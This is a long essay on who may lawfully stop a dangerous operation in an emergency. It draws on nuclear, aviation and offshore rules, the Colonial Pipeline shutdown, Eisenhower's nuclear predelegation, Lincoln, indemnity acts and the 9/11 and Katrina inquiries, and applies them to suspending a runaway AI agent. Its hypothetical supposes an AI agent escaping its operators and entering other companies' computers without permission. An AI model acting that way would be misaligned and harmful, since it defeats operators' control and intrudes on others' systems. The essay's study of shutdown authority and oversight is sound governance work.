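| Nuclear, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | The plant, with a senior operator's approval | Immediate need to protect the public, and no adequate lawful alternative apparent | Licence conditions and technical specifications | The Commission, within an hour for technical specifications |
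| Aviation, 14 CFR 91.3 | Pilot in command | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | General flight rules, as far as the emergency requires | Air traffic control, as soon as possible after departing from a clearance; the FAA in writing, on request |
| Shipping, SOLAS V/34-1 | Master | Professional judgement that the decision is necessary | Orders from the owner, charterer or others | Nobody named in this rule |
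| Offshore, 30 CFR 250.1930 | All personnel | Imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm | Work instructions | Those doing the work, at once; a written record of the restart as soon as practicable |

An offshore worker can only stop a job or decline to do it. A pilot can do almost anything with the aircraft, including things the rules normally forbid, and a nuclear senior operator can approve steps that the licence prohibits. Regulators have given these broader powers to a few trained people, while a large number of workers can stop or refuse a job.

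### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021, a stop decision by control-room staff at Colonial Pipeline, which carries roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, had national consequences. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee the following month that an employee had found a ransom note on an office computer shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May and alerted the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered work to stop. Staff began shutting the pipeline down at about 5:55 a.m. and by 6:10 a.m. had confirmed that all 5,500 miles had stopped.

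The supervisor faced much the same uncertainty as the engineer in the invented case. He knew that attackers were inside the office network, but nobody knew whether they had reached the separate systems that control the pipeline. Blount defended the shutdown as a way to keep the attack from spreading to those systems. The company gave the order itself and needed no regulator's permission to halt its own pipeline. Blount kept for himself the decision to pay about $4.4 million in ransom, and told the senators that it had been his choice.

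Shutting down the line took about 15 minutes, but Colonial did not begin restarting it until the evening of 12 May. By then filling stations across the Southeast had run dry, partly because drivers were buying more than they needed. Senators questioned Blount about the ransom and the old remote-access account the attackers had used, which had no second login check. Officials had complained that Colonial contacted the FBI but not the federal cybersecurity agency. Before the end of May, the Transportation Security Administration ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to that agency within 12 hours.

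A year later the pipeline safety regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, issued a notice of probable violation and proposed penalties of $986,400. The regulator alleged that Colonial had not prepared adequately to shut down and restart the system manually, and that this failure contributed to the national effects of the outage. It did not fault the supervisor for stopping the line. The allegations came from an inspection in 2020, before the attack, and the notice only starts a process in which the company can reply.

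An AI company that permits its engineers to stop a model should plan the restart at the same time. It needs to decide who may switch the model back on, what that person must check first, and which customers need a substitute while the model is off.

### How far the comparison holds for AI companies

Nobody licenses the engineers who run frontier AI systems. A nuclear senior operator's licence expires after six years, according to the eCFR, and requires the holder to complete a requalification programme and have a medical examination every two years. An AI company chooses its on-call engineers by its own standards, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the engineer on shift understands the system she is about to switch off. This is a serious objection to giving her a pilot's discretion to do whatever the emergency seems to require, but a weaker one to letting her stop an operation, which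 an offshore worker can do without a licence.

AI hazards are also less familiar than nuclear ones. A senior operator at a nuclear plant can tell from its specifications which limit she is breaking, and reviewers can measure her decision against them. No comparable document lists safe operating conditions for an AI agent that has started acting on other people's computers, and engineers may disagree about whether its behaviour is dangerous. This is not a decisive objection to a similar rule for AI, because the Commission wrote its rule after Three Mile Island for accidents that experts had not foreseen. When a hazard is poorly understood, there is more reason to let someone act, but it is harder to judge afterwards whether she acted reasonably.

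AI companies mostly lack practice, though they could gain some fairly quickly. Offshore operators must drill on realistic scenarios and critique each drill to find weaknesses, and new workers learn the stop-work procedure at orientation. Independent reviewers must examine every part of a nuclear plant's emergency preparedness programme at least once every 24 months. AI companies have only a few months' experience with formal pause rules such as OpenAI's. A company could run a night drill next week, but its engineers would still lack experience of the many small incidents that have taught pilots and operators what a false alarm looks like.

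Whether stopping is the safe choice depends on what the engineer stops. Halting an internal test delays a research team. Suspending a released model can interrupt a hospital or a government's security work, just as the Colonial Pipeline shutdown left drivers without petrol. The older industries do not all assume that stopping is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a ship without power may drift onto rocks, so pilots and masters have discretion instead of a standing instruction to halt. Unlike a pipeline, a suspended model may be back in service within minutes once somebody decides it is safe, but that decision may take days if nobody knows how the agent escaped.

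These differences suggest a graded rule. Any employee could stop an internal test. A trained on-call engineer could suspend a released product if she could not quickly confine the problem to one account. A senior person would review the suspension within hours, but the engineer would not need approval first, just as nuclear plant staff do not need the Commission's agreement before they act.

Companies might fear that such a rule would invite needless shutdowns, or that an attacker could use a fake alarm to make an engineer take a competitor's service offline. The offshore rule partly addresses this by requiring a danger that could "reasonably be expected" to cause harm, which excludes a hunch or a grudge but not a convincing fake. Colonial's supervisor acted on a real attack, but he stopped a system that the attackers may never have reached, and a rule like this will inevitably allow some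 mistakes of that kind. Accepting them is easier to justify when the company can restart quickly.

### Suspending the model

Under a statute modelled on the offshore rule, the engineer's authority would no longer depend on whether she had read the intent statement. The law would also override any company policy that reserved suspensions for the head of infrastructure. Colleagues who received her stop notice would have to comply at once instead of debating her rank. The company could not lawfully punish her for issuing the notice, a protection SB 53 does not give her. The statute would not settle whether customers could sue her.

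Legislators would have to rewrite the threshold, because the offshore definition probably would not cover the engineer's situation. An agent that has entered a few companies' systems and read their files probably creates no imminent risk of death, serious injury or environmental harm. A better trigger would be that an AI system is acting on computers without permission and the staff on duty cannot confirm they have control of it. The engineer could establish both facts without predicting how much harm the agent would do. Legislators could sensibly borrow the limit in the aviation rule and let her depart from the rules only as far as the emergency requires.

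An on-call engineer would also benefit from a rule like the one in SOLAS, because her company's contracts may promise customers continuous service. A law could bar customers and managers from restricting any suspension that she judges necessary. Ship masters' experience is a reason not to expect too much from such a law. If a company can quietly take an engineer off the on-call roster after an unpopular suspension, the next engineer will notice, whatever the law provides. She would be more reassured by evidence that the company had thanked people for stopping work, even when they turned out to be wrong.

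A reporting duty would also help with her second decision. A nuclear plant must tell the regulator within an hour of departing from its specifications, so an operator who makes that call is obeying the law and need not ask whether her employer would mind. If an AI statute required a similar call after any emergency suspension, the engineer could give the agency the essential facts without relying on implied permission to disclose them. The statute should list those facts, since an open-ended duty would again leave her guessing whether to disclose customers' data.

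### Cutting off the servers

These rules would do little for the agency's duty officer when he orders the cloud provider to disconnect the company's servers. The pilot, the master and the senior operator all control the thing in danger, and the rules lift restrictions on how they run it. The offshore worker can stop a job on the platform. None of them can give orders to an unrelated company, as the duty officer is trying to do. He controls no servers, so there is no restriction for such a rule to lift.

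The nuclear rules also treat national security separately from safety. The eCFR's *Specific terms and conditions of licenses* lets a plant depart from its licence in a national security emergency only if Congress or the President has established that emergency by law or order. The action must also serve objectives that the "national command authority", meaning the President and the Secretary of Defense, has designated through the Commission. Since even a plant acting on its own reactor for national security reasons must wait for a decision near the top of government, the rule is a poor precedent for an official who wants to act on somebody else's machines before senior officials can be reached.

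The provider's night manager is a much better candidate for the exception. She controls the machines, can see some of what they are doing, and may be worried about breaching a customer's contract. A law could allow her to suspend a customer's servers briefly if she reasonably believed that an AI system was using them to break into other computers, and could protect her job if she did. The official would give her evidence, as air traffic controllers give information to a pilot, and she would decide. But a manager who was unconvinced, or whose employer valued the customer, could still refuse, which would do real harm if the official was right.

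The offshore rules contain another arrangement that the provider and the AI company could adopt without legislation. When several platforms and drilling units work together, the operator must name in advance one person with ultimate work authority over the whole operation, and everybody must know who it is. An AI company could agree in its hosting contract that either its on-call engineer or the provider's night manager may disconnect the servers, that the other must comply immediately, and that only a named person may reconnect them. The agency's official could call either of them. If both refused, or if the servers' provider had never signed such a contract, he would still need a power that only legislators can grant.

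## Public consent before the act and approval after it

If legislators gave the agency's official the power to disconnect servers, his order could be lawful, but the people it harmed would still want to know why they should accept it. A hospital that depends on those servers may lose its appointment system for a night, and neither its managers nor its patients voted on the intent statement that guided him. They would have better reason to accept the order if their representatives had agreed to its purpose before the emergency. Failing that, their representatives could examine the act afterwards and approve it.

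### What counts as agreement in advance

Citizens of a democracy seldom consent to particular decisions, but they elect the legislators who make laws that anyone can read, and they can vote those legislators out. A purpose that leaders agree on privately lacks these public controls. How far it can legitimately bind other people depends on who took part, whether the public could read the result and whether a legislature examined it.

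Signatories can easily agree to losses that others will bear. In the invented case, the two leaders accepted commercial loss on behalf of the hospital as well as the company. Publishing the agreement would let the hospital object, or at least arrange a backup. A legislature can raise the concerns of people who would never hear of the agreement, and a committee can do so in private if some details must stay secret.

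If officials settle the purpose of a shutdown months ahead, they can consult people who are still able to judge the trade-off fairly. A hospital's managers, for example, do not yet know whether a shutdown will cut them off or save them from a runaway agent. Fair judgment is harder once the servers are off and everybody knows who lost. Officials lose this advantage if they make the agreement privately.

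### Eisenhower's secret instructions

In the 1950s the United States settled a far graver matter in advance and in secret: who could order a nuclear response if a Soviet attack killed the President or cut him off from his forces before he could order one himself. The answer was predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance, for use if they cannot reach their superiors. The Eisenhower administration's 1956 security policy, reproduced in President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, “Basic National Security Policy”*, left any such authorization to the President, and Eisenhower gave one on 22 May 1957.

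Officials at the State and Defense departments then drafted detailed instructions, which they were still revising in May 1960. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains their text and history. Eisenhower tightened the wording several times so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also wrote parts of the text (Feaver and Geers, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*).

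The authority went to a handful of the most senior commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons if there was no time to get a decision from the President or no way to reach him, and only in listed situations, which included a nuclear attack on the United States, a submarine launching missiles at it, and a major assault on large American forces abroad. Their authority lasted only until they could communicate with the President or whoever was acting for him.

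Separate orders added further conditions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gave the head of Strategic Air Command one power, still classified, that he could use only after an authenticated nuclear attack and only if he could not reach the Joint Chiefs. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to respect agreements with friendly countries whose territory he used and to warn bomber crews that he might recall them.

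These terms are much tighter than those in the two leaders' intent statement, but they still left much to judgement. Burr notes that the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Warsaw Pact tanks had overwhelmed those forces in West Germany, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, was sure that they would leak to allied governments. He feared that the allies would then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. The instructions were therefore secret partly because the people in whose countries the weapons might explode would probably have objected. It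 is hard to claim that those people consented to a purpose kept from them for that reason.

General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command from 1957, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons, but Burr describes no disclosure to Congress of the instructions themselves. Historians began to mention the instructions in print only in the early 1980s. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) provided the first documentary proof in March 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that Kennedy and Johnson appeared to have continued the arrangement. The government released the instructions in 2001, with passages still blacked out, eight years after the Archive first asked for them.

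### What scholars made of predelegation

Feaver and Geers make a good case for predelegation. Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, never to be used without authority, and to remain under unusually strict civilian control. Predelegation easily served the first aim, because an enemy could no longer prevent retaliation by killing the country's leaders. It also kept the legal chain of command intact, since the President's advance instructions replaced the order he would have given. He could make them as narrow as he liked and resume control when communications returned.

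Their main objection is that everything then depends on a few people's integrity. A commander who can launch without the President must hold everything he needs to make an unauthorized launch look authorized. General Curtis LeMay, Power's predecessor, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Eisenhower's instructions allowed a response to an attack, not to preparations for one. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960, later wrote that the admiral there had passed the authority Eisenhower had given him on to subordinates, whom Eisenhower had not chosen, because the admiral so often lost contact with Washington.

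Secrecy also hid poor plans from criticism. Under a plan called Furtherance, the United States would in certain circumstances have launched a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President had died or disappeared. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against either country alone. Outsiders had had no chance to ask why a Soviet attack should lead to a strike on China.

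The political scientist Peter Roman, whom Burr quotes, asked why civilian leaders "willingly reduced their control on such a critical area". Burr's account suggests this was partly because Eisenhower trusted his commanders and thought that Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, asks whether the Constitution allows Congress to limit such delegations, or at least to make the President report them. She worries that delegation weakens civilian command, that the subordinate may not act as the President intended, and that the public may never learn who decided.

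Eisenhower could have reported the instructions to Congress with little loss of the speed he wanted. A committee could have read them in closed session years before any attack and questioned the part about conventional war. Feaver and Geers observe that the government should publish presidential delegations in the Federal Register but never published these. They accept that full publication would help an enemy defeat the system, although revealing some information helps deter an attack.

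### A framework that only the companies have read

The American government and the leading AI companies repeated part of this pattern in August 2026. By then, officials had worked out the details of the voluntary review framework that President Trump ordered in June, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework and that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework covers review before release, not emergencies, but it is the nearest real example of AI companies and an executive agreeing on a purpose in private.

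Only a handful of companies took part in the discussions. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms left out worried they could not decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. Nolan quotes an objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or even disclose that they were taking part.

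Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says it wanted the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority behind them. Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI cases, reports in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) that the government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. The government claimed that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that the list of partners with early access came from the companies' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

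Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a list of organizations that hold powerful unreleased models would help thieves. It is harder to defend withholding the one record the government identified as covering its legal authority, a draft order it called privileged. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) offers a sensible way to decide what to publish. Export rules have long published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish which capabilities trigger a review without revealing how it tests for them.

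Congress was not a party to the framework either. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that two senators had written to ask how far industry had influenced it. Deeks's worry about hidden decision-makers applies here. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book, also discusses how AI adds its own opacity to the usual secrecy of national security. In an emergency, citizens might not be able to learn what the officials had agreed, or why the system behaved as it did.

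### The White House Accord

The administration published its next agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the four layers each company promises: controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the whole system.

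Anyone can read the Accord and compare a company's conduct with it, which is an improvement on the August framework. In December the signatories also agreed to have the internal team and auditor in place by the end of 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Yet Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can legally enforce the Accord.

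Trump called the Accord "almost like a constitution". The American Constitution took effect only after conventions in nine states had ratified it, while seven people signed the Accord and Congress did not vote on it. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories as writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Until Congress codifies them, the company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the board decides what to tell customers and the public.

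The Accord has two gaps for a duty officer. None of its four layers settles who may stop a system when senior people are asleep, and not every firm that rents out computers signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, so an official calling one of their data centres could not appeal to a promise made in the Accord.

| Agreement | Who agreed | Who could read it at the time | Part played by the legislature | Authority for someone cut off from superiors |
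|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions, 1957–60 | An elected president | Six or seven commanders and the officials who drafted them | None recorded; one general mentioned his authority | Yes, in listed situations, until contact resumed |
| Pre-release framework, August 2026 | The administration and a few companies | Those briefed | None; senators asked questions afterwards | Unknown |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The President and six companies | Everyone | None | None in the published commitments |
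| The invented intent statement | The heads of one company and one agency | Their staff, if the leaders circulate it | None | Not by itself |

Eisenhower's arrangement was the most carefully drafted of the four and the only one known to give authority to subordinates. The Accord was the most open. A duty officer could rely on public consent only if the document were carefully drafted, open and approved by a legislature.

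### Acting first and asking afterwards

No agreement covers everything, so officials will have to seek acceptance for some decisions after making them. John Locke gave the classic defence of such decisions in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that the executive must sometimes act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it", a power he called prerogative. His reasons were that legislators are not always sitting and that following the law strictly can do harm, for example by preventing people from pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

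Locke rested prerogative on the people's trust in their ruler. They tolerate it while the ruler plainly uses it for their good, but if he abuses it, they have no judge on earth. A duty officer holds no such trust, since the public has never heard of him. But the missing judge is much less of a problem in his case. His director can dismiss him, a court can review his order, and a committee can summon him, so society risks less by forgiving him than by forgiving a king.

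English judges accepted in 1606 that anyone, not only an official, could pull down a house to stop a fire spreading through a town without being liable to its owner. This defence of necessity protects the person who acts, but it doesn't oblige the neighbours to pull down a house when he tells them to, and modern courts apply it narrowly.

Abraham Lincoln openly relied on Congress to approve his emergency measures after he had taken them. After southern forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, while Congress was not sitting, he blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, and authorized the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a judge examine one's detention. He summoned Congress for 4 July and wrote in a message to it that he had taken the military measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to popular demand and public necessity, trusting that Congress would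 ratify them. He also wrote that he believed he had done nothing beyond Congress's constitutional power.

Lincoln asked Congress to approve only what it could have authorized beforehand. In August 1861 it approved his orders on the army, navy and militia, giving them the same force as if it had authorized them in advance. It did not mention his suspension of habeas corpus. Lincoln argued that he had broken no law, because the Constitution permits suspension during a rebellion without specifying who may order it. Congress did not legislate on the matter until March 1863.

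Lincoln had authorized his commanding general, or the officer on the spot, to suspend habeas corpus along the railway to Washington, a small case of predelegation. In May 1861 soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland secessionist, and the officer holding him cited the President's authority when he refused a judge's demand to produce him. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that the President had no power to suspend habeas corpus, let alone to delegate that power to a soldier. The 1863 Act eventually protected officers who were sued over arrests if they had acted on the President's order. A duty officer with only a statement of purpose would have no such order to cite. His best hope would be for the director to announce the act as her own, as Lincoln did.

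### Acts of indemnity

In Britain, Parliament can make that protection formal by passing an act of indemnity, a statute that frees people from liability for breaking the law or makes lawful what was unlawful when they did it. In his *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey called such acts "the legalisation of illegality". He thought that in an invasion or a riot, ministers may have to break the law for the sake of legality itself and trust Parliament to protect them later.

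Dicey thought this still left officials constrained. They cannot know whether Parliament will pass an indemnity act, and public suspicion that they have abused their powers makes Parliament less likely to do so. An act also protects them only for what its wording covers. He thought the indemnity of 1801, which followed years of detaining suspected traitors without trial, would not have protected an official who treated a prisoner with reckless cruelty.

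Indemnities have covered junior people too. In September 1766, after a bad harvest, the government banned corn exports by royal order while Parliament was not sitting, without statutory power to do so. Parliament then indemnified those who had advised the ban and those who had enforced it. More recently, Denmark's government ordered a cull of mink without legal authority, and its parliament then passed a law to supply that authority.

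A duty officer who disconnects one company for one night should not expect the same treatment. Legislators find time for an indemnity when a whole government needs one or when thousands of officials face lawsuits, but they might well leave a single officer to the courts. They also face human-rights limits that Dicey's Parliament did not, as the Belfast ruling on the old custody orders showed. An indemnity that cancelled the company's claim for compensation could breach similar limits, while one that protected the officer and left the state to pay would be easier to defend.

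### Gross, Dyzenhaus, and Posner and Vermeule

Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, turned the idea of later approval into a general proposal in his 2003 article *Chaos and Rules*. He thought that governments that stretch the law to fit an emergency damage it permanently, because courts and officials keep using the stretched version. He preferred that officials who face a catastrophe and have no lawful remedy break the law, admit it publicly and accept the consequences. The public then decides, directly or through its institutions, whether to approve. Legislators may indemnify the official, prosecutors may drop the case or a jury may acquit, but any of them may also refuse. Gross wanted this uncertainty because it makes officials think hard before they act.

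Gross's proposal suits a president better than a night officer. A president can explain himself on television and seek re-election, but a civil servant usually needs permission to speak publicly and may commit an offence by describing a classified incident. A president who guesses wrong may lose an election, while the officer may lose her job and savings over a decision that mainly benefits other people, so she will probably do nothing, even when Gross would want her to act. His scheme could still work for a junior official if her director had to publish the facts promptly and either accept or decline responsibility, though most of the openness would then come from the director.

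In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, rejects the proposal. He wants the rule of law to govern emergencies too, with legislators, officials and judges designing suitable controls. One of his examples is a British tribunal for deportation cases, where a lawyer with security clearance can test secret evidence on behalf of the person facing deportation. He warns of legal "black holes", where no law constrains officials, and "grey holes", where some procedure exists but is too weak to matter. He considers grey holes worse because they make uncontrolled power look lawful.

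Dyzenhaus's argument is stronger for junior officials. During an emergency, an officer needs to know what she may do, and a promise that the nation will judge her motives later does not help her decide. Dyzenhaus's warning also applies to intent statements, since an official with a signed statement of purpose but no listed powers and no reviewer can feel authorized when nobody has authorized him. Legislators in several countries have already debated shutdown powers for AI, so a runaway agent on rented servers is no longer the unforeseeable catastrophe that Gross's proposal depends on, though he could rightly reply that lawmakers will never foresee everything.

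Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, think both sides overrate law. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that in a crisis legislators and judges lack the information and speed to control a president, and mostly give him what he asks for. They think politics restrains him instead, because he needs public support and so has reason to show good faith, for instance by disclosing information, appointing people from the other party or creating an independent commission.

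Recent events give their account some support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democratic lawmakers promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. But the poll can't show that voters were judging any particular emergency decision. They may have been thinking of jobs, electricity bills or a nearby data centre, and the election came nearly five months after the directive to Anthropic.

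Voters also could not punish or reward officials for a framework they had not read. The federal centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. If that continues, the public will have even less independent evidence for judging a president's claim that he had to act.

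Even if Posner and Vermeule are right about presidents, their argument is of little use to a duty officer, who has no party, voters or reputation to rely on. Political pressure reaches him only through his director, who may defend him or may find it convenient not to. Their argument supports making a known politician answer for what the officer does, but it is a poor reason to do without a written delegation.

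### Consent and approval for the three acts

Consent in advance suits the engineer's suspension of the model. The company can publish a rule stating when, and for how long, duty staff may suspend the service. The hospital can then refuse the contract, pay for a substitute or complain to its legislators. Its acceptance would not be democratic consent, and a hospital with no other supplier has little real choice, but it would know the terms. The company can ratify a suspension that goes further than the published rule, but it cannot approve on its customers' behalf, so it should also explain itself to those it cut off.

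Disclosure needs advance consent most, because later approval cannot make the facts secret again, even if it excuses the engineer. The two leaders are the wrong people to consent when the facts belong to customers. A legislature could hear from those customers before it passed a law requiring disclosure, and could let a committee monitor how the agency uses the information. Without such a law, the engineer could fall back on approval afterwards, but this is realistic only if she disclosed no more than containment needed.

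The order to the cloud provider needs a legislature's consent, in a public statute, because it compels an outside company. Eisenhower's example doesn't help the official, because Eisenhower was delegating power over his own forces. Gross's proposal fits poorly even if no statute exists and the danger is extreme. If the official tells the night manager that he is only asking, he is no longer giving an unlawful order. If he hides the fact that he is only asking, he deceives the one person whose judgement could have checked his own, and he will have to admit that too when he asks the public to approve.

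If she agrees, she also takes a risk for the public by cutting off a paying customer at the request of a caller who cannot compel her. An indemnity for that night should cover her too, as Parliament's 1766 indemnity covered the people who enforced the ban on corn exports.

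## How inquiries have judged officials who acted without clear authority

Before a legislature can indemnify an official, someone has to establish what the official did and why. After a disaster, governments often give that job to an inquiry, a temporary body that collects documents, questions witnesses and publishes findings. Inquiries can seldom punish anyone, and British law forbids public inquiries from ruling on civil or criminal liability. Their reports still matter a great deal to the officials they describe, because employers, ministers and newspapers tend to treat the findings as settled.

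Four inquiries have examined officials whose authority was unclear, missing or unused. They investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017 and Denmark's mink cull in 2020.

### The order to land every aircraft

On the morning of 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney started work as national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's Command Center, which manages the flow of air traffic across the United States. By 9:25 a.m. its staff knew that two airliners had hit the World Trade Center, that a hijacker had spoken of having more than one plane, and that controllers had lost track of a third airliner. At 9:42 they learned from news reports that a plane had struck the Pentagon.

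Almost every day, managers at the Command Center ordered ground stops, which keep aircraft from taking off, but only for particular airports or regions. Nobody had ever told every aircraft in the country to land, and no rule clearly gave that decision to Sliney or anyone else.

A manager at the Command Center asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop. The Command Center ordered one while headquarters executives were still discussing it. After the Pentagon was hit, Sliney consulted the supervisors and specialists around him and ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident.

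At a public hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004), Senator Slade Gorton suggested to Sliney that, at least on one level, neither decision had been his to make. Sliney agreed, but said he had believed he had the authority because his job was to keep the national airspace operating safely and efficiently. He described the national ground stop as a natural extension of the smaller ones already in place. Monte Belger, the agency's acting deputy administrator that day, said Sliney had not needed permission from headquarters. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* praised staff at the agency's facilities for thinking "outside the box" and carrying out an unprecedented order flawlessly.

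Gorton also asked whether the decisions had helped or hurt Sliney's career. Sliney said they had done neither. He had heard that somebody was surprised by them, but nobody had criticized him directly.

The commissioners were much harder on headquarters. John Lehman called it a "black hole", where requests went up and nothing came back. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland who were tracking the hijacked United Flight 93 offered to call a nearby military base for help. The Command Center told them that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, it suggested to headquarters that somebody would have to decide soon, and was told that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters never asked the military for help with the flight, which crashed at 10:03.

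Controllers in Boston had ignored the same procedure an hour earlier. They telephoned the regional air defence sector directly about the first hijacked plane, which gave the military nine minutes' notice before it hit the North Tower, the longest warning it received for any of the four flights. The sector's commander asked his superior, General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch fighters. Arnold recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". Arnold called his own headquarters straight afterwards.

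Sliney had cleared the skies on his own judgement, but he hesitated over a power further from his usual work. Shortly before the hearing, nearly three years after the attacks, he was managing radar control for New York's airports when an unidentified aircraft approached the city at 16,000 feet. The military asked whether he was requesting that it intervene. He replied that he was only reporting facts, because he did not know whether he could ask for a fighter. He spent several minutes finding out that he could, and by then the aircraft had passed Manhattan. It was on a photographic mission that nobody had coordinated with controllers.

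### The fighters from Andrews

General David Wherley commanded the 113th Wing of the District of Columbia Air National Guard, based at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington. After hearing second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air, he called and reached an agent with a phone at each ear. The agent was relaying instructions from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from the Vice President.

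An order to use force normally passes from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander responsible for the region. Wherley's instructions bypassed the Secretary of Defense and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that defends the continent's airspace. He was told to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. He translated this for his pilots as "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. The first of his fighters took off at 10:38, and he gave the "weapons free" instruction to the pilots who took off from 10:42 onwards.

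Other fighters, from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, were already over the city under NORAD's control. The Vice President wrongly believed their pilots had permission to shoot, and told the Secretary of Defense so at 10:39. The permission had reached the air defence sector at 10:31, but officers there were unsure how the pilots should apply it and did not pass it on. The Langley pilots' only orders were to identify aircraft by type and tail number.

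The 9/11 Commission set out these facts without blaming Wherley, but it did not quite clear him either. Its statement that the morning brought no discredit on operational staff covers the air defence sector and the aviation agency, but not the Andrews wing. The President and Vice President said they had not known that the Andrews fighters were in the air. Wherley's career did not suffer, and he later commanded the whole District of Columbia National Guard.

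Wherley's instructions could have gone badly wrong. At about 10:30 the White House received a report of another hijacked plane five to ten miles away, and the Vice President again authorized fighters to shoot it down, but it was a medical helicopter. If the Andrews pilots had been over Washington ten minutes earlier with permission to shoot on their own judgement, they might have encountered it. Neither Wherley's initiative nor the other officers' caution made any difference, because the last hijacked plane had crashed before either group of pilots received its orders.

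### Waiting for requests after Hurricane Katrina

In the Katrina case, Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, had all the authority he needed. He could declare an incident of national significance, convene a group of senior officials from across government to plan ahead, and appoint a federal coordinator. He could also invoke an annex to the national plan that told agencies to send help without waiting for states to request it. On Saturday 27 August 2005, two days before landfall, the National Weather Service predicted that the hurricane would strike New Orleans as a category 4 or 5 storm. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had already rehearsed such a storm in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, whose scenario included water over three quarters of the city and 60,000 deaths.

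He convened the group about 36 hours after the storm hit. He never invoked the annex, and the coordinator he chose, FEMA director Michael Brown, had not taken the required training. Federal officials on the scene eventually stopped waiting. Over several days they bypassed the usual procedures and sent aid without proper requests from the states or clear direction from Washington.

In *A Failure of Initiative*, its February 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, a US House select committee mainly criticised officials for not taking the initiative. The committee wrote that officials at every level seemed to be waiting for a disaster that fitted their plans, and it blamed a "risk-averse culture" in big government. It praised people who "took matters into their own hands", among them Gregory Henderson, a doctor who raided pharmacies for medicine with the help of New Orleans police officers and set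 up clinics in hotels.

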